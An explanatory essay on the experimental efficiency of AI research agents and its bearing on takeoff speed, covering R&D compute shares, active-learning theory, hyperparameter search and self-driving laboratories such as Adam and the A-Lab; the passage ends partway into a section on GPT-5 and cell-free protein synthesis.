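# How efficiently AI agents run experiments, and what it means for takeoff speed

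## What experiments cost in AI research and why their efficiency matters

In AI research, experimental efficiency is how much a researcher learns from trial runs relative to what those runs cost. The researcher may be a person or an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own by writing code and operating a computer. Companies now use agents to help build the next generation of AI. But researchers accept few changes to an AI system until a trial on expensive chips has shown that the change helps, so agents that write code very quickly may still have to wait for chips. How much that wait slows progress depends partly on how much researchers learn from each trial.

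### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a team is building a language model, a program that learns to predict text from large amounts of writing. A researcher suspects that the model would reason better if its training text included a higher proportion of computer code. Trying this on the full-size model could take months, so the researcher first tests the idea on a small model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researcher writes a script that trains the small model twice, once on the usual mixture of text and once on a mixture with more code. Both runs use GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, costs about $2 an hour.

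When the runs finish, the researcher gives both models the same tests. If the code-heavy model scores 41.8% and the other 41.1%, the gap may be luck, because training starts from random numbers and takes its data in random order, so the same recipe run twice gives two different scores. Repeating both runs would reduce the uncertainty but double the cost. Even a real gain at one billion parameters can disappear at thirty billion. The researcher then chooses whether to repeat the comparison, test at a larger size, try a different share of code, or drop the idea and move to the next one.

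*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle at AI companies. Researchers generate and rank ideas, design experiments, run them and analyse the results, which suggest further ideas. Running the experiment is trivial in the example above, but at large scale it requires specialised skill, because engineers must spread the work over many machines and step in when something starts to fail.

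### Labour, compute and taste

Research of this kind draws on labour, experimental compute and research taste. Labour is the skilled working time spent writing the script, fixing its bugs and watching the run. Experimental compute is the computing power used for trial runs that inform research, as opposed to the final training of a released model. Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of this skill in AI systems, uses the term "experimental taste" for the part that remains once someone else has chosen the problem. In the example, choosing to ask about training text takes research taste in the broad sense, while picking a billion parameters for the stand-in and not reading too much into 0.7 points take experimental taste.

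Agents already supply a great deal of labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human effort in mid-August 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code its engineers were merging by May 2026. These figures measure activity, and an agent's workday may not accomplish as much as a person's. Anthropic also warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity.

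Agents cannot create more chips, but they can use existing ones more or less efficiently. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so agents do not explain all of the increase. Agents can make code run faster, which lets the same chips do more. Anthropic tests this by asking each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach four times. The result is impressive, but the task is small and tidy, and the programs a leading company runs every day presumably rarely have that much room for improvement.

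Research taste is the input that people have delegated least to AI. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. Models do seem to be improving at it, though. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments where the human choice was poor, this doesn't show that the model has better taste than the researchers, but Anthropic's best model five months earlier scored only 51% on the same measure.

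### Where the compute goes

The final training run, which produces the released AI model, accounts for a small part of research and development (R&D) spending, though discussions of a model's cost usually refer to that run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, with the other 90% going to experiments and other research. It based the total on press reports that gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter after spreading its cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which puts research compute at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. It then estimated that final runs cost about $500 million, counting models OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. It shifted this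 window slightly late because models come out some time after their training.

The 10% figure is uncertain. For GPT-4.5, a large model in that group, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low ends multiply to a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends to about $1.2 billion. Even at the high end, GPT-4.5 would have taken less than a quarter of the R&D compute budget, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere seems to hold.

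Final training runs also account for a minority of R&D compute spending outside OpenAI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) applied the same method to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The most direct count comes from a non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the GPU-hours used to develop the institute's Olmo 3 family of open language models, rather than inferring compute use from financial accounts.

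| Developer | Period or project | R&D compute | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | 82.2% |

MiniMax's higher share may mean that a company behind the frontier can copy what works and skip some of the searching, although Z.ai is also behind and its share is close to OpenAI's. Much of the MiniMax figure also depends on a rough guess about one model, Hailuo 02. Without that model's family, the share drops to around 12%. Denain and Wu do not think three companies are enough to answer the question.

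"Everything else" includes more than experiments. At the three companies, it also covers generating artificial training data and training models that are never released to the public. The Olmo 3 count leaves out data generation and covers searches for good training settings, comparisons of data mixtures, failed runs, and ablations (runs that remove one component to see whether it mattered), so its 82% is the closest available figure for experimental compute alone. The company figures measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and people stop to debug, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic performed than of the money spent.

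The Olmo 3 data also show which parts of development need the most experimentation. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, had the lowest development share, at 68.5%. The share was 97.5% for mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, combined with the work of choosing data mixtures. It was above 91% for every stage of post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour afterwards. Morrison and colleagues had earlier found that development took only about half the total in a pipeline that was mostly pretraining. They attribute the rise to the added stages, each of which brings its own settings and data choices to test.

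When development uses so much of the compute, more efficient experiments can make a large difference. If the Olmo 3 team had learned the same things with half the development compute, it would have freed about 3.4 million GPU-hours, enough to make the final runs more than three times as large. The team could also have used those hours to run more experiments and learn more.

### Takeoff with a fixed stock of chips

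Much of what experiments discover improves algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. As a simple measure, the paper uses the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

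People produced most of that improvement. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating such research to far exceeding human ability, and one route to a fast takeoff is a software-only intelligence explosion: accelerating AI progress driven by better software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that this could happen. Better AI does more and better research, which yields better AI, and the cycle speeds up if each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one. A simulation from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, builds the loop from two inputs. Cognitive labour rises in step with the quality of the software, and compute for experiments stays constant. (Usage varies. Cunningham and colleagues keep "intelligence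 explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and call the milder case a self-sustaining acceleration.)

AI companies keep adding chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it used roughly half of its 2025 compute for R&D. Assuming a fixed number of chips is still sensible for studying a fast takeoff, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. A software loop that finished within months would have to run mostly on existing hardware.

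If AI supplies almost unlimited research labour while the stock of chips stays fixed, progress could stall for lack of compute, or better experiments could substitute for more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a formal version of the first possibility, in which labour and compute are such strong complements that extra labour soon adds almost nothing. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Jaffe and Sherburn treat experimental taste as a multiplier on compute, so that doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the chips available for experiments. If they are right, researchers with better taste could learn more from the same stock of chips.

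Agents' labour is also not quite "almost unlimited", because it uses chips too, through inference compute, the computing power that goes into running a trained model. By mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference compute a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At $2 an hour, $600 would rent an H100 for 300 hours. Customer prices include a margin, so the agents use less chip time than this suggests, but what they use comes from the same stock of chips that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of AI companies' R&D budgets that goes to inference.

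### Per experiment, per GPU-hour, per dollar

An agent's experimental efficiency can be measured in several ways, which can give different rankings. Suppose a person solves a problem in 10 runs of three GPU-hours each, and an agent solves it in 40 runs of one GPU-hour each. The person is four times as efficient in results per experiment, often called sample efficiency, but only a third more efficient in experimental compute, using 30 GPU-hours against the agent's 40. If each of the person's runs had taken five GPU-hours, the agent would have used less compute while still needing four times as many experiments.

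At $2 per GPU-hour, the person's chips cost $60 and the agent's cost $80. If the person works 24 hours at $100 an hour and the agent's inference costs $100, the totals are $2,460 for the person and $180 for the agent. The person costs nearly fourteen times as much, even though the agent uses more GPU-hours, the scarce resource. Total cost may be the most useful measure for a company that can rent as many chips as it likes, but it can be badly misleading when the supply of chips is fixed.

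Jaffe and Sherburn score a model by its compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. The best model they tested had a multiplier of 2.3, but its average cost per run was about a thirtieth of the human experts'. Most of the cost saving presumably comes from not having to pay experts, because the 40 H100-hours allowed for each attempt would cost only about $80 to rent.

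The multiplier excludes the compute a model spends on its own thinking, which the test limits only through a cap on total elapsed time. It also describes serial experiments, which run one after another so that each can build on the last. A multiplier of two therefore means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean that half the hardware would be enough, because extra time lets a researcher plan more experiments in light of earlier results, whereas extra chips only increase how many can run at once.

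## How much well-chosen experiments can save in theory

How large a compute multiplier could become depends on how much a researcher can save by choosing experiments well. Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this question as active learning, in which the learner chooses which data point to have labelled or which experiment to run next. Compared with passive learning, where the examples arrive at random, choosing cuts the number of experiments from a thousand to ten on some problems and saves almost nothing on others.

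### Finding a threshold

Suppose a team wants to know how high it can set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's parameters, before training fails. Every run below some threshold succeeds and every run above it fails. The team places the possible learning rates on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants to locate the threshold to within ε.

If the team tries learning rates at random, it learns only that the threshold lies between the highest rate that worked and the lowest that failed. That gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of runs, so the team needs on the order of 1/ε runs. With binary search, the team starts in the middle of the scale. If that run succeeds, the threshold must be in the upper half, so the next run goes in the middle of that half. Each run halves the remaining range, so log₂(1/ε) runs are enough.

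For ε = 0.001, random trials need about a thousand runs and binary search needs ten, because halving a range ten times divides it by 1,024. Ten more runs of binary search would locate the threshold to within a millionth, which would take random trials about a million runs. This exponential saving comes from using earlier results to choose each run. If the team fixed an evenly spaced grid in advance, it would still need 999 runs.

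### Searching a long list

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) shows how easily this saving can disappear. Suppose data points lie on a circle, and all are positive except those in one short arc that contains a fraction ε of the data. The circle has room for 1/ε such arcs that don't overlap. A positive label rules out only the arc containing that point, so the learner must query about half the arcs to have even odds of finding the negative one. Even with the best choice of queries, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels, the same as with random examples.

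An AI team has a similar problem if only one of 1,000 proposed changes to a training recipe works. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 runs on average, unless the team has reason to try certain changes first.

Dasgupta explains the difference with a "splitting index". Learning means telling apart pairs of hypotheses that disagree, and the index is the fraction of those pairs that a good query is sure to eliminate. The index is one half for the threshold and about ε for the short arcs, and the number of labels needed is roughly inversely proportional to it. The difficulty can also vary within one problem. If the negative arc covers a tenth of the circle, about ten random queries should hit it, and two binary searches then find its ends with about ten queries each. The total is about 30 queries, compared with about a thousand random examples for the same accuracy.

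Sometimes a different kind of experiment restores the saving. Dasgupta gives a geometric case in which a few points from a second circle let the learner go back to splitting the hypotheses in half. In the training example, the team could switch on 500 of the changes in a single run. Whether the model improves would show which half contains the useful change, and ten such runs would find it. This works only if the useless changes are harmless and don't interfere with the useful one, which is a strong assumption for 500 changes to a training recipe. Still, finding a better kind of experiment can save far more than choosing carefully among the obvious ones.

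### When the results are unreliable

Real results rarely fit a simple hypothesis perfectly. Suppose even the best threshold gets a fraction ν of cases wrong, either because some runs fail for unrelated reasons or because the truth is more complicated than a threshold. Kääriäinen (2006) proved that an active learner may then need on the order of ν²/ε² labels to get within ε of that error rate. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) strengthened this to dν²/ε², where d measures how flexible the set of hypotheses is. The corresponding bound for random examples is dν/ε², so choosing examples saves a factor of about 1/ν on these problems.

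For example, if ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, active learning needs about 10,000 labels and passive learning about 100,000, ignoring d and the constants. In the noise-free case, active learning needed only ten. With noise, its saving over passive learning stays tenfold however small ε becomes.

These bounds describe the worst case, and it was long unclear whether active learning always helps when the data are noisy. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that it does. In the main term of the result, the number of labels needed is the number for passive learning multiplied by a factor proportional to the best achievable error rate, which agrees with the tenfold saving in the example.

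Some kinds of noise reduce the savings much less. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) explains that exponential savings remain possible if the true rule is among the hypotheses and random noise flips each label with a probability safely below one half. The learner can then repeat each question and take a majority vote. If every run near the threshold gave the wrong answer a quarter of the time, 25 repeats at each of the ten steps would find the threshold about 97% of the time. That is 250 runs instead of ten, but locating the threshold a thousand times more precisely would still take only ten more steps.

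The hard case is a label close to a coin flip. If one answer is right with probability ½ + ε and the other with ½ − ε, any learner needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to tell which is more likely. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that a learner can often avoid needing so many if it may answer "don't know" for a penalty slightly smaller than the average error of a guess. Similarly, a researcher can leave unsettled which of two nearly equal settings is better. That helps when either setting will do, but not when progress depends on accumulating many small gains.

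On real data, the savings from active learning have been modest. Beygelzimer and colleagues trained programs to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and needed labels for less than a third of the examples to match ordinary training. With a second version of their method, they needed 40% to 82% of the labels on five other datasets, and error rates were mostly close to those of ordinary training.

### How many repeats a small gain needs

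In AI research, a run usually produces a score, and the same recipe gives a different score each time. Suppose a new recipe is truly 1% better than the old one, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 2%. If a researcher runs each recipe once, the better one scores higher only about 64% of the time.

By the standard formula for comparing two averages, each recipe needs about 15.7 × (spread ÷ gain)² runs for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of runs. With a spread of 2% and a gain of 1%, each recipe needs 63 runs, or 126 in total. A gain of 2% would need only 16 runs of each, and a gain of 0.5% would need about 250.

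Skipping repeat runs is worse when a researcher tests many ideas. Suppose ten changes all do nothing, and the researcher tries each one once against a well-measured baseline. The best of the ten will appear to beat the baseline by about 3% on average, just by luck. AI agents rarely repeat their runs, so they risk mistaking this kind of luck for a real improvement.

Good design can reduce the number of repeats. If a researcher runs both recipes with the same random seeds, and this makes their scores rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.75, 16 pairs of runs are enough. But the saving stays fourfold as the gains being measured shrink.

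### Expected information gain

The examples above differ in how much a single run is likely to reveal. In 1956 the statistician Lindley proposed a measure of this based on information theory, now called expected information gain. In the notation of Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, θ is what the researcher wants to learn, ξ is the design of the experiment and y is its result:

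EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − E[ H[p(θ | y, ξ)] ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For n equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂(n) bits. The first term is the researcher's uncertainty before the experiment. The second is the uncertainty that will remain afterwards, averaged over the possible results and weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the learning-rate threshold is equally likely to lie in any of eight intervals, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. A run in the middle leaves four intervals whether it succeeds or fails, so 2 bits remain and the gain is 1 bit. A run at the top of the lowest interval is usually less useful. One time in eight it fails, which shows that the threshold is in the lowest interval, but seven times in eight it succeeds and leaves seven intervals, or 2.81 bits. The expected gain is 3 − (7/8 × 2.81), or about 0.54 bits.

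By the same calculation, the expected gain from the middle run falls from 1 bit to 0.19 if its result is wrong a quarter of the time. If the result is right only 51% of the time, the gain is about 0.0003 bits, so answering even one yes-or-no question would take thousands of runs. When one change in 1,000 works, the first test yields about 0.011 of the 10 bits the team needs.

When compute is scarce, a researcher should compare experiments by the information gained per GPU-hour. A small run that yields 0.3 bits for 10 GPU-hours is a better choice than a full-size run that yields 0.9 bits for 100, provided the 0.3 figure already accounts for the chance that the small result won't carry over to the large model.

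Expected information gain is hard to get right in practice because it depends on the researcher's model of how experiments turn out, and a poor model leads to poor choices. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that simple rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model. Calculating the gain also takes a lot of computation for complicated problems, although newer methods need much less.

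### Bayesian optimisation and successive halving

Most of the time, an AI team wants a better model more than it wants knowledge for its own sake. Bayesian optimisation applies similar reasoning to finding the best settings, and people use it mostly for hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that someone must choose before training starts. It works in a loop:

1. Run a few experiments with varied settings and record the scores.
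2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of any untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Use a rule called an acquisition function to pick the most promising setting to try next.
4. Run that experiment, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best score is 41%. The surrogate model predicts 41.5% for setting A, give or take 0.2 points, and 41% for setting B, give or take 2 points. A will almost certainly beat the best score by a little, and its expected improvement is 0.5 points. B is as likely to be worse as better, but it could be much better, so its expected improvement is 0.8 points and the method tries it first.

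Bayesian optimisation in this form trains every candidate to the end. Successive halving saves compute by stopping weak runs early. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes successive halving as giving every candidate an equal share of a small budget, discarding the worse half, and repeating until one is left.

With 64 candidates and 384 GPU-hours, the search runs in six rounds of 64 GPU-hours each. All 64 candidates train for one hour, the best 32 train for two more, the best 16 for another four, and so on until the last two get 32 hours each. By the end, the two finalists have trained for 63 hours each. Training all 64 candidates that long would take 4,032 GPU-hours, more than ten times as much.

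Successive halving may discard recipes in the first hour that start slowly but finish well. Noise also limits how much it can save. *Hyperband* (2016), which builds on successive halving, includes a bound in which the budget needed to find the best candidate grows with the sum of 1/gap² over the others, where each gap is how far that candidate falls short of the best. Eliminating bad candidates therefore takes little of the budget, and most of it goes on telling the good ones apart.

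### How far these methods beat random search

*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known test of these methods, a competition held in 2020. Teams submitted programs that tuned standard machine-learning models on 60 hidden problems, with 128 trials per problem in 16 rounds of eight. The winning program, from Huawei, did as well with 128 trials as random search would have done with 15,512, which makes it 121 times as efficient. The twentieth-placed program was 24 times as efficient as random search, and free tools with their default settings were 1.2 to 21.5 times as efficient. All of the top 20 teams used surrogate models of some kind.

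The figure of 121 is correct but easy to misread. It is so large because random search improves very slowly once it has found decent settings. On the competition's scale, where one random guess scores 0 on average and the best known settings score 100, random search scored 75.8 and the winner 93.5. The winner's shortfall was therefore about a quarter of random search's. The models were also small enough to train without a GPU, so the result is weak evidence of how much a good method would save on a large language model.

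A more recent test is closer to AI research. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave each method 24 GPU-hours to improve the training of a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each trial lasted five minutes. The score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Every method started from settings that scored about 0.991.

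| Method | Mean best score | Standard deviation over three searches |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES with suggestions from Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

TPE improved on the starting score about four times as much as random search did, partly because it mostly learned to avoid settings that ran out of memory. Random search wasted 56% of its trials on such settings.

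TPE and Opus 4.6 differ by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between searches. If that were the true difference, confirming it would take around 2,000 searches with each method, at 24 GPU-hours per search. The combined method's lead is much larger, and five searches per method would normally be enough to detect it, but Ferreira and colleagues ran only three. Newer Claude models have since replaced Opus 4.6, so the ranking may no longer hold.

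The combined method probably does well because CMA-ES keeps careful track of past results, while the language model adds knowledge about training that CMA-ES lacks, such as what a learning rate is. At least the smaller language models tested were poor at keeping track of results themselves. The language model made the suggestion in only 30% of trials. When a mid-sized open model made 80% of the suggestions, the results were worse than with CMA-ES alone.

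*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) also suggests that prior knowledge helps. Language-model agents searched for a program to detect collisions in dashcam videos, and after 50 experiments their best score was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. The choice of architecture explained most of the variation in scores, and the agents could draw on prior knowledge of architectures. Li has ties to the software that ran the experiments, so this is weaker evidence than the other two comparisons.

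### Serial and parallel experiments

In binary search, the choice of each run depends on the previous result. A team that runs several experiments at once can divide the range into more pieces per round, but it learns less from each run. The table shows what it takes to locate the learning-rate threshold to within a thousandth of the scale.

| Runs at the same time | Rounds | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
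| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Rainforth and colleagues note that adaptive designs usually beat designs chosen all at once, because each choice can use the results so far. But running experiments in parallel can save time. If each run takes an hour and can use only an eighth of the team's chips, running eight at a time finishes in four hours, while running one at a time takes ten hours and leaves most of the chips idle. If a run could use every chip and finish eight times as fast, running one at a time would take an hour and a quarter. Small experiments often can't use a whole cluster that efficiently, which is one reason AI companies run so many at once.

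For some questions, it hardly matters whether experiments run in sequence or all at once. When a researcher needs 63 repeats of two recipes, the first few results don't change what the remaining runs should be, so all 126 can go at once. More generally, if results depend linearly on the unknown quantities and the noise is normally distributed with a known spread, the researcher can work out the most informative set of runs before seeing any data. Running in sequence helps moderately when a team is searching 1,000 unrelated changes for the one that works, because the team can stop when it finds that change, which saves half the runs on average.

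An AI that is better at learning from each result has the largest advantage over running experiments as a batch when results change what to try next. The advantage is smaller if most of the work is confirming small gains, because a company can do that work in parallel.

### What a superhuman experimenter could gain

Most of the large savings above are relative to random trials, but human experts don't experiment at random. A competent engineer would already use binary search to find the learning-rate threshold. A superhuman experimenter could not do much better with the same runs, because a yes-or-no result carries at most one bit, and no strategy is guaranteed to identify one of 1,000 possibilities in fewer than ten runs. To do much better, it would have to get more out of each run, for example by predicting from the first few minutes of training whether the run will fail.

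The remaining exponential savings are in problems that experts still search one item at a time. If an AI finds a way to rule out half the possibilities with each run, as in the example of switching on 500 changes together, it can replace hundreds of runs with ten. Nobody knows how many AI research problems could be searched this way without people having noticed.

Better prior knowledge would help most when an AI has to test a long list of candidates one at a time. If it could rule out all but 32 of the 1,000 candidate changes beforehand, the average search would fall from about 500 runs to about 16, a thirtyfold reduction. Narrowing the possible learning-rate thresholds by the same factor would only cut a binary search from ten runs to five.

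Where noise dominates, even a superhuman experimenter can expect only a constant-factor saving. The factor could be large, but it would quickly be offset as the gains left to find get smaller. An experimenter who needs only a sixteenth of the usual compute to confirm a given gain can detect gains a quarter as large with the usual amount. If the remaining improvements to AI training shrink to a quarter of their current size as researchers find the easy ones, that experimenter will need as much compute for each discovery as an ordinary researcher needs today.

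## Automated laboratories and tests of exploration outside AI research

Chemists and biologists have let machines choose real experiments since at least 2004, and some have counted how many experiments this saved. The machines often need far fewer experiments than random choice does, but the gap is much smaller in the few comparisons with human experts. Games that count every move allow a more direct comparison between people and AI, and on one such test the best models now need fewer moves than a typical person.

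### How an automated laboratory works

In an automated laboratory, or self-driving lab, a model proposes an experiment, robots carry it out and instruments measure the result. The model then uses the result to propose the next experiment. This is a closed loop because results go back to the model without a person interpreting them first. People usually still load the ingredients and fix what breaks. The model may be a Bayesian optimiser, a language model or a program that reasons with logical rules.

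An automated laboratory can speed up research in two ways. Its robots can run more experiments per day than people, and a model that chooses experiments well may need fewer of them to reach the goal. These gains multiply, so a laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments per day and needs only a sixth as many would finish in a sixtieth of the time. But only the sixfold gain, which comes from choosing well, would help a researcher who can't run more experiments than before.

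### Adam, the robot scientist

The project behind the robot scientist Adam began with yeast genetics. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes a system that worked out which genes control which steps in the chain of reactions yeast uses to make certain amino acids. A strain missing one of these genes cannot complete the corresponding step, so it grows only if given a compound from further along the chain. The system held a logical model of the whole chain, chose which strain to grow on which nutrients, and used each result to rule out some of the remaining explanations.

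The tests differed in price, so the team compared strategies by total cost. The system's choices cost about a hundredth as much as choosing tests at random and a third as much as always choosing the cheapest test, which can waste money on tests with predictable results.

The system had a hundredfold advantage over random choice, but its performance was only "competitive with human performance". Twenty years later, many reports of large savings still use random choice as their only comparison.

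*The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam, a system that generated its own hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with laboratory robots. The team then confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments.

### The A-Lab and the dispute over its materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. Users give it a target compound that calculations predict to be stable, and it looks for a recipe. A model trained on published recipes first generates up to five recipes by analogy with similar materials, and a second model picks the temperature. Robots mix the ingredient powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind up the product and place it in an X-ray instrument. Software then identifies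 the crystals in the sample from its X-ray pattern.

If the target makes up no more than half of the sample, an active-learning algorithm takes over. It assumes that solids mostly react two at a time, and it records each such reaction observed. The A-Lab can skip a new recipe that would lead to the same intermediate products as an old one, which sometimes removes up to 80% of the recipes to consider. The algorithm also avoids intermediates that leave little energy to drive the final step. For one calcium iron phosphate, it found a route with nearly ten times as much energy left for that step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

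The A-Lab ran for 17 days and tested 353 recipes, of which 30% produced their targets. By the corrected count, it made 36 of 57 targets, 30 of them with recipes based on the published literature. Active learning improved the yield of nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced nothing. Learning from its own failures therefore increased the number of targets it made by about a fifth. These numbers don't measure how many recipes a good chemist would have needed.

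The original A-Lab paper reported 41 successes out of 58 targets and described the materials as novel. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined those products and two more that the team had made by intervening manually, and concluded that none of the 43 was a new material. They thought that the software had misread most of the X-ray patterns, and that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The calculations used to choose the targets give each element its own positions, so an ordered version of such a material appears as a separate compound.

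Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes out of 57. After checking the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged the other four inconclusive. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so a success may be a material that chemists already knew.

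Misread measurements inflate the A-Lab's final count and also affect which experiments it runs, because its next step depends on what its software reports. A false success ends the search too early, and a false failure leads to trying unnecessary recipes.

Errors in the theory also waste experiments. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the calculated stability of three failed targets was wrong. Every attempt to make one of them, a lanthanum manganese oxide, produced a simpler oxide instead. Chemists make that simpler oxide routinely, even though it is highly unstable according to the calculations. If the target isn't stable, no recipe would have helped, and a laboratory that relies on the calculation will keep running experiments on it.

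### Acceleration factors

To compare automated laboratories, researchers often use the acceleration factor. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define it as

AF = n_ref / n_AL

where n_AL is the number of experiments the active-learning method needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and n_ref is the number a simpler reference strategy needs to reach the same level. If random choice takes 120 experiments to find a sufficiently tough material and the model takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6. This has the same form as the compute multiplier used for AI research, with experiments in place of computing power.

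Adesiji and colleagues collected 33 factors, which ranged from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. Most came from replaying a method's choices on a table of old results or a simulation. Only seven were each calculated from two separate campaigns of physical experiments, and their median was 18. That higher median is encouraging, but two of the seven describe the same set of experiments, and laboratories may be more likely to publish a comparison that went well. Only 40% of the 111 studies the review first examined had tried to measure their performance.

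A speedup factor also depends heavily on the chosen target. In one project, a robot printed and crushed small plastic structures to find the toughest design. Its optimiser matched the best result from a regular grid of designs 18 times as fast as the grid did. With the optimiser's own best result as the target, the factor was 56. The highest factor in the review, 100, came from a simulated search for metal films in which an optimiser took 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples.

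The factors tend to be higher when there are more settings to adjust, because random samples cover a large space thinly. Adesiji and colleagues also compared the best result from each method after the same number of experiments. The optimiser's lead usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per setting (40 to 80 experiments for four settings), then shrank as random search caught up.

Only two of the 33 factors involve people, and both are 1.3. In the first, people took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, while an optimiser took 10. In the second, on battery electrolytes, random search did slightly better than human choices.

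A third study in the review reported no acceleration factor but is more informative. Fifty expert chemists and an optimiser each had 100 experiments to improve the yield of a chemical reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they knew what usually works. By the fifteenth, the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

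The chemists therefore had better prior knowledge, but the optimiser made better use of the results. A language model could in principle combine both strengths, because it starts with a good deal of chemical knowledge.

### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this with GPT-5, a language model from 2025, on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Researchers break cells open and mix the contents, known as lysate, with DNA for the protein they want, salts, energy sources and other ingredients. Finding a cheap mixture is hard because so many ingredients can be varied.

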